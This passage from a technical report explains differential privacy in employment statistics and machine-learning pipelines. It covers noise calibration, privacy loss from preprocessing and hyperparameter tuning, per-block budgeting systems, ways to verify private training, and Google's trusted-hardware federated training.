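The logarithm gives the shop with three employees no real protection, because no other whole number lies in its range. It also hides the resort's size far more than necessary, since Disneyland publishes a figure that looks rounded to the nearest thousand. Webb and colleagues add that an outsider could survey local residents about where they work. The survey's error would grow roughly with the square root of the employer's size, so the square root matches what a determined rival could learn anyway.

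The more accurate method first releases a noisy size for each establishment and uses it to calculate a likely upper limit. It then lowers any size above its limit to that limit, and sets the noise in a total according to the largest limit in the group. If that limit is 10,000 employees, the noise has to hide a change of only about 100, compared with 10,000 under ordinary differential privacy. The agency can publish the amount of noise because it depends only on figures that are already noisy.

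### Results on real employment records

Webb and colleagues tested this on confidential BLS records from one undisclosed state and quarter, with a total μ of about 2.28. The state's employment total was off by 118 jobs, compared with 6,198 for a simpler method that adds noise to the square root of each total. In half of the detailed industries, the error was between 14 jobs too few and 12 too many. All but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true figures.

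The median county was short by 11 jobs, but Webb and colleagues report an average county shortfall of 4,331. That average is inconsistent with the state's error of 118, because the county errors should add up to the state error. The simpler method has a slightly larger average shortfall, 4,604, which suggests that the county comparison left out some jobs under both methods.

Researchers tested ordinary differential privacy on artificial data for New Jersey, where the largest of 208,868 establishments has 7,629 employees. They called the resulting data "fairly useless". The noise formula explains this result, since at their setting for detailed industries it gives an average error of about 11,600 jobs per industry before later corrections, and the median industry has only 79 establishments.

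The guarantee behind the good results on the real data is fairly weak. At μ = 2.28, a rival who considers 36,000 and 36,190 employees equally likely could guess correctly up to 87% of the time. This value of μ covers three months of employment figures, without wages. If the BLS released four quarters this way and the employer's size stayed the same, μ would double and the limit would rise to 98.9%. Regular publication therefore weakens the guarantee over time, as a monthly budget reset does.

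Privacy loss would also accumulate if a state and the BLS each released noisy statistics, but the agencies could calculate the combined loss. If each used μ = 2.28 with the same ranges, the combined μ would be 3.2. Agencies can't do a similar calculation when they withhold figures, which is a strong reason to prefer noise. The BLS had not switched to noise when the paper appeared in 2026.

The method may not suit a supply-chain ledger, because it doesn't hide who is in the data. An employer's existence is public, but whether a particular hotel buys from a particular retailer may be secret.

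## Training pipelines in use and what their accounting omits

Query products such as Snowflake's and BigQuery's release counts and totals, and subtract the privacy loss of each answer from a budget. The third firm needs more than counts and totals because it wants to train a forecasting model on the retailer's ledger. Its training pipeline, the series of programs that turns stored records into a working model, copies and cleans the records, tries out settings, trains the model, tests it, and repeats the process when new records arrive. Each step reads the retailer's data, but a budget that counts only the distributor's queries omits all of them.

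### Handing over the records

Training code usually expects a file with one row per sale. If the retailer exports that file, the firm holds exact records, and no budget limits what it does with them. The retailer can avoid this by adding noise to each row before export, or by running the firm's program on its own computers and releasing only the finished model.

If the firm added noise to each row, later processing wouldn't weaken the guarantee, so it could clean the data, tune its model and retrain every week without any further accounting. But the results would be less accurate, as with the coin-toss method. For sums, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, note that the error grows with the number of contributions, whereas noise added once to the total stays the same size.

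Suppliers might share 10,000 orders of 1 to 100 items each, with noise added to every order at ε = 1. The noise on each order then averages 100 items, as much as the largest order. In the total of about 505,000 items, the errors partly cancel and leave an average error of about 11,300, compared with 100 if noise is added once, to the total. A forecasting model also needs the relationships between columns. If each row has ten columns to protect and their ε values must add up to 1, an equal split gives each column an ε of 0.1, and the noise in each averages ten times that column's range.

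Running the program where the data is stored avoids this loss of accuracy but doesn't by itself make the training private. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, an example's gradient is a scaled copy of its features. Anyone who receives exact gradients can almost read the records from them. The program therefore has to add noise, and the retailer has to make sure that it does.

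### Preparation reads the records too

Before training, programs discard faulty records, remove duplicates and rescale the numbers. The proofs for DP-SGD cover only the steps after this stage and assume that adding one record changes one training example.

Suppose the program divides every order by the largest one on the ledger, which is 100 items. If someone then orders 5,000, every other scaled value shrinks by a factor of 50. One record has changed every training example, so the ε calculated for training no longer holds. Removing duplicates causes a milder version of the problem. If the program deletes any record that closely resembles an earlier one, adding one record can cause several others to be deleted. At the manufacturer's ε of 1.6 and δ of 10⁻⁵, the rule for groups gives no guarantee once a single record changes seven training examples.

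Fixed limits or public data avoid the problem. *When to spend privacy* (2026) describes image experiments that computed each feature's mean and spread from 12,000 public records and used them to scale the private ones. A program can also count what it reads from the private data toward its privacy budget, ε. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts taxi ride times. It scales distances by a fixed range and uses a noisy average speed for each hour of the day. The developer divides the pipeline's ε among preparation, training and testing.

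Computing simple statistics privately adds little to the total privacy loss. Suppose the manufacturer wants the mean and spread of 20 measurements, each clipped to a range of 0 to 1, over its 100,000 records. This takes 40 sums, which one record can change by a combined length of at most √40, or about 6.3. With μ = 0.1, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of only 0.0006. The total μ for preparation and training rises from 0.41 to 0.42.

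The stated privacy guarantee for Google's VaultGemma model covers sequences "after sampling and packing", so it does not cover building the tokenizer or filtering the data. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which another program builds by looking for common strings in sample text. According to *VaultGemma*, Google reused the "non-private" tokenizer of its earlier models, with about 256,000 entries, and Gemma 2's filters, which remove some personal information. The tokenizer probably leaks little, since a string has to be common to become an entry. But if a manufacturer builds a tokenizer from its own repair logs, a big customer's name could become an entry that anyone with the model's files can read.

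### Each trial run reads the data again

Engineers usually train a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate or the clipping bound, and keep the best version. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that the chosen setting can reveal records. They trained a simple classifier on 40 invented points, with and without eight added outliers. Raising one setting only reduced accuracy on the original points, but with the outliers its best value was about 8. Anyone who learns the chosen value can guess whether the outliers were in the data. Tuning without noise and then training once with noise, a common practice, does not prevent this leak.

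Making every trial private closes the gap, but the cost can be the full sum of the trials' ε values. To see why, suppose a run goes badly with probability p when a certain record is absent and e^ε · p when it is present. The best of m runs is bad only if all m are bad, which has probability

pᵐ without the record and e^(mε) · pᵐ with it.

The ratio is e^(mε), so the total privacy loss is mε. Accounting can't improve on this, because the loss is real.

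Papernot and Steinke address this by making the number of runs random and keeping it secret. The program draws a number, performs that many private runs with randomly chosen settings, and releases only the best model. A bad result no longer implies many bad runs, because there may have been just one. If each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the released model satisfies 2ε or 3ε, depending on how the program draws the number but not on the average number of runs.

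For Gaussian noise, the increase can be even smaller. The table shows the results of their formula for runs with ρ = 0.1 each, at δ = 10⁻⁶, using the distribution that gives 2ε.

| What the program releases | Total ε |
|---|---|
| The result of one run | 2.5 |
| The best of a random number of runs, ten on average | 3.7 |
| The best of exactly ten runs | 8.4 |

With the distribution in the table, the method has a 27% chance of trying only one setting. Papernot and Steinke got better results from a Poisson distribution, which rarely gives so few runs when the average is ten. The score used to pick the best run may also need noise, and the proof doesn't apply if an engineer looks at the first results before choosing the next settings. The number of runs also has to stay secret, and the computing time can reveal it.

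Many published results, including van der Maaten and Hannun's comparison of private prediction with private training, leave out the privacy loss from tuning hyperparameters. Google trained each configuration seven times with different learning rates to fit VaultGemma's scaling laws, but its privacy accounting does not include those runs. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that using default settings adds no privacy loss, if good defaults exist, and describes private tuning as "in its infancy".

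Testing the finished model also uses private records, and noise makes the result less reliable. In Lécuyer and colleagues' experiments with taxi rides, 37.9% of the private models that passed an ordinary test missed their accuracy target on new data, compared with 5.1% of models without privacy. A stricter test that allows for the likely effect of the noise cut the private models' failure rate to 0.5% but needed more data.

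### A separate budget for each block of data

Records keep arriving, and several teams may want to train on them. If the retailer counts every model's privacy loss against one budget for the whole ledger, it eventually has to stop using the ledger, including records that have never been used for training.

Sage, Lécuyer and colleagues' platform, instead divides the data into blocks, such as one per day, and gives each block its own budget. A model uses budget only from the blocks it trains on. When a block's budget runs out, Sage retires the block. As in parallel composition, the privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest loss of any block, even though several models may share a block.

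Suppose the retailer retrains a forecasting model every week on the last four weeks of sales, using ε = 0.25 each time. With a single budget of 1, it has to stop after four models. If each weekly block has its own budget of 1 instead, the retailer can continue for years, because each block is used in four models and reaches its limit just as its data become too old to use. But a second team with the same needs would have no budget left.

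Training separately on each block and combining the results would also keep the accounts separate, but each block would need its own noise. In the taxi tests, a simple model trained this way needed ten times as much data to pass its accuracy test with blocks of 500,000 rides, and almost 100 times as much with blocks of 100,000.

Lécuyer and colleagues simulated a stream of new models on their training platform, Sage, with a limit of ε = 1 for each record. Sage could handle up to 0.7 new models an hour and release them within a day. Older accounting methods could handle at most 0.5 an hour, and releases took over three days. Sage starts each model on a small privacy budget and doubles the budget or the data until the model passes its quality test. Its accounting includes the privacy loss from failed attempts, which most published results omit.

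In *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) built the idea into Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns computing jobs to machines. Their version, PrivateKube, treats privacy budget as a resource like memory, except that jobs use it up permanently. They tested it on Amazon reviews, with ε = 10 for each block and about 300 requests a day for 50 days. Three quarters of the requests were for simple statistics and the rest for models.

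| Unit of privacy | Requests granted | Share of about 15,000 | Accuracy of one text classifier at ε = 0.5 (77% without privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 13,800 | 92% | 72% |
| One user's reviews from one day | 10,400 | 69% | 70% |
| One user | 6,700 | 45% | 68% |

An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee, and if it covers each day separately, simple addition gives an ε of 300 for someone who posts on 30 days. Luo and colleagues also chose the models' designs without differential privacy, using 1% of the data that they had set aside. That is fine for public reviews, but private records used this way would have no protection.

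Block budgets work because new blocks bring new budget. When the unit of protection is a user, a block has to hold all of that user's records, including future ones, so only new users bring new budget. Lécuyer and colleagues think a mature company is unlikely to gain users fast enough. A retailer with a stable set of customers has the same problem. With a lifetime budget of 1 for each customer, it could train its weekly model on them only four times. A consortium of ten companies, with each company as the unit, would run out of budget just as quickly.

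Newer systems mostly ration the privacy budget better. *DPack* (Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues, 2022; final version 2025) chooses jobs to fit as many as possible into the remaining budgets. On a workload based on Alibaba's computing records, it completed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as PrivateKube. But it granted only 60% of the jobs that asked for no more than their fair share, compared with 90% for PrivateKube. *DPolicy* (2025) deals with the combined risk of many releases, and *Big Bird* (2025) deals with budgets shared among websites that don't trust one another.

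Sage and PrivateKube both rely on the developer to add enough noise. If a program requests ε = 0.5 and then adds too little noise, or none, the platform still records 0.5.

### Proving that a program added the noise

A data owner can't confirm that training was private by testing the finished model, and so needs evidence about the training itself. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every private training program has a non-private counterpart that can't be distinguished from it by querying the trained model. The counterpart's model reveals the training data to anyone who knows a secret key.

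A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Shamsabadi and colleagues applied it to DP-SGD in a system called Confidential-DPproof. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), the model's owner proves to an auditor that training met the promised guarantee, and the auditor learns nothing about the records or the model.

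However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the proof has a gap because the model's owner chooses the training data. An owner could, for example, enter the hotel's order 100 times and correctly prove that each copy had record-level protection. The paper suggests also proving that independent, trusted parties produced the records. A permissioned ledger suits this well because members already sign its transactions. The proof would also have to show that each transaction appears only once.

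The other difficulty is the amount of data exchange and computing time that proofs require. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) reports that a proof for DP-SGD is so large that Confidential-DPproof needs the two parties to exchange a lot of data. For ordinary training without noise, *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that take under a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64. As a crude estimate, if the time grew in proportion to parameters and batch size, the manufacturer's 1,000 steps would take up to about half an hour to prove, and VaultGemma's training up to about 2,600 years on the same hardware. Private training would take longer to prove because the proof also has to cover the clipping and the noise.

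*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes a method that lets the public check a model's privacy guarantee with less computation than training takes. It applies to simple models with convex training problems, such as logistic regression. For 100,000 records and 20 parameters, a checker would compute 100,000 gradients and 340 random numbers, while ten ordinary training passes through the data would take a million gradients.

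Special hardware can provide evidence of how larger models were trained. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a protected processor that monitors DP-SGD on ordinary graphics chips and issues evidence that others can check, with "only modest overhead". *DataGuard* (2026) builds the tracking of clipping and noise into the AI chip itself. Its guarantee doesn't cover anything computed off that chip, which would usually include data preparation.

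### Google's encrypted training system

Google now uses trusted hardware to train models for its Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it works:

1. Google publishes the exact training program in a public log.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data and uploads them with a policy that names the permitted program.
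3. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption keys only to hardware running that program.
4. The program trains the model with noise, and Google's operators see only what it releases.

EDH-IIoT releases answers before recording them in its ledger, which allows repeated queries. Google's system prevents this because its program can release a result only if the key service records the new state at the same moment. If the program crashes, it can restart only from a point after its last release, so nobody can make it repeat a round with fresh noise.

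Collecting the data before training also improved the results. For a Japanese model, the older system trained on phones as they became available and used data from 8.5 million of them in 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because it has all the data before training starts, it can space out the uses of each phone's data. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, it used each phone at most three times, compared with eight for the older system, so it needed less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

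In a live test, the new English model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and corrections. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old model, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Google describes the lower ρ as a privacy budget three times smaller, but by the simple conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so they had little tuning to account for, but they may have missed better settings.

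The hardware proves which program ran, but someone still has to check that the program is private. For example, the paper's sample program, which is only meant to demonstrate the interface, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a sum. Even if one person could change that sum by only 1, the most extreme results would be possible with only one of the two datasets, so δ would be at least 1/21. Anyone who knows what to look for can spot this in the published code.

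Protected hardware also leaks information that ε doesn't measure. Bell-Clark and colleagues found that an insider at Google could learn something from the length of encrypted messages between machines. If the insider fakes all uploads but one, a 190-byte message means the remaining person used Reddit on Android, and 217 bytes means an Apple device. Google's software now adds a random amount of padding, with its own ε and δ. Leaks through timing and memory access remain open problems.

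A retailer could use the same design to avoid exporting its records. It would encrypt them under a policy that lets only the third firm's published program use them, and that firm would receive only the trained model.

### Running everything through one accountant

Per-query accounting can, in principle, cover all these gaps, because gradients, scaling averages and test scores are all queries. If every program that touches the records has to go through one privacy accountant, the composition theorems cover the whole pipeline. The proofs for DP-SGD already work this way, so the mathematics carries over, but the practical requirements are harder to meet.

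First, the accountant needs a tighter method than adding up ε values, which is what EDH-IIoT's ledger does. For the manufacturer's first setup, addition over 1,000 gradients gives a total ε above 800 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even after allowing for random sampling, whereas the approximation used earlier gives 1.6.

Unlike EDH-IIoT, the accountant also can't share its whole log with every member. If the log showed which records were in each batch, the sampling would no longer be secret and the manufacturer's ε would rise to about 18. Google's system has a milder form of this problem. Its operators can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Google claims no benefit from sampling. Storing the answers would also waste space. A gradient with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so one training run would add 4 gigabytes to every member's copy of the log. Reusing old answers would save nothing,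 because the parameters change at every step.

All the ε values in a total must refer to the same unit of privacy. If the distributor's queries protect single orders and the forecasting model protects whole customers, their ε values can't be added until they are converted to a common unit with the rule for groups of records.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can bypass the privacy accountant. Engineers often open the raw records when a model misbehaves, and no ε covers that inspection. Google can prevent this because its operators never hold the keys. But a supplier on a shared ledger has to read the retailer's orders to fill them, so it can also train a model on them, and the accountant would not record that training.
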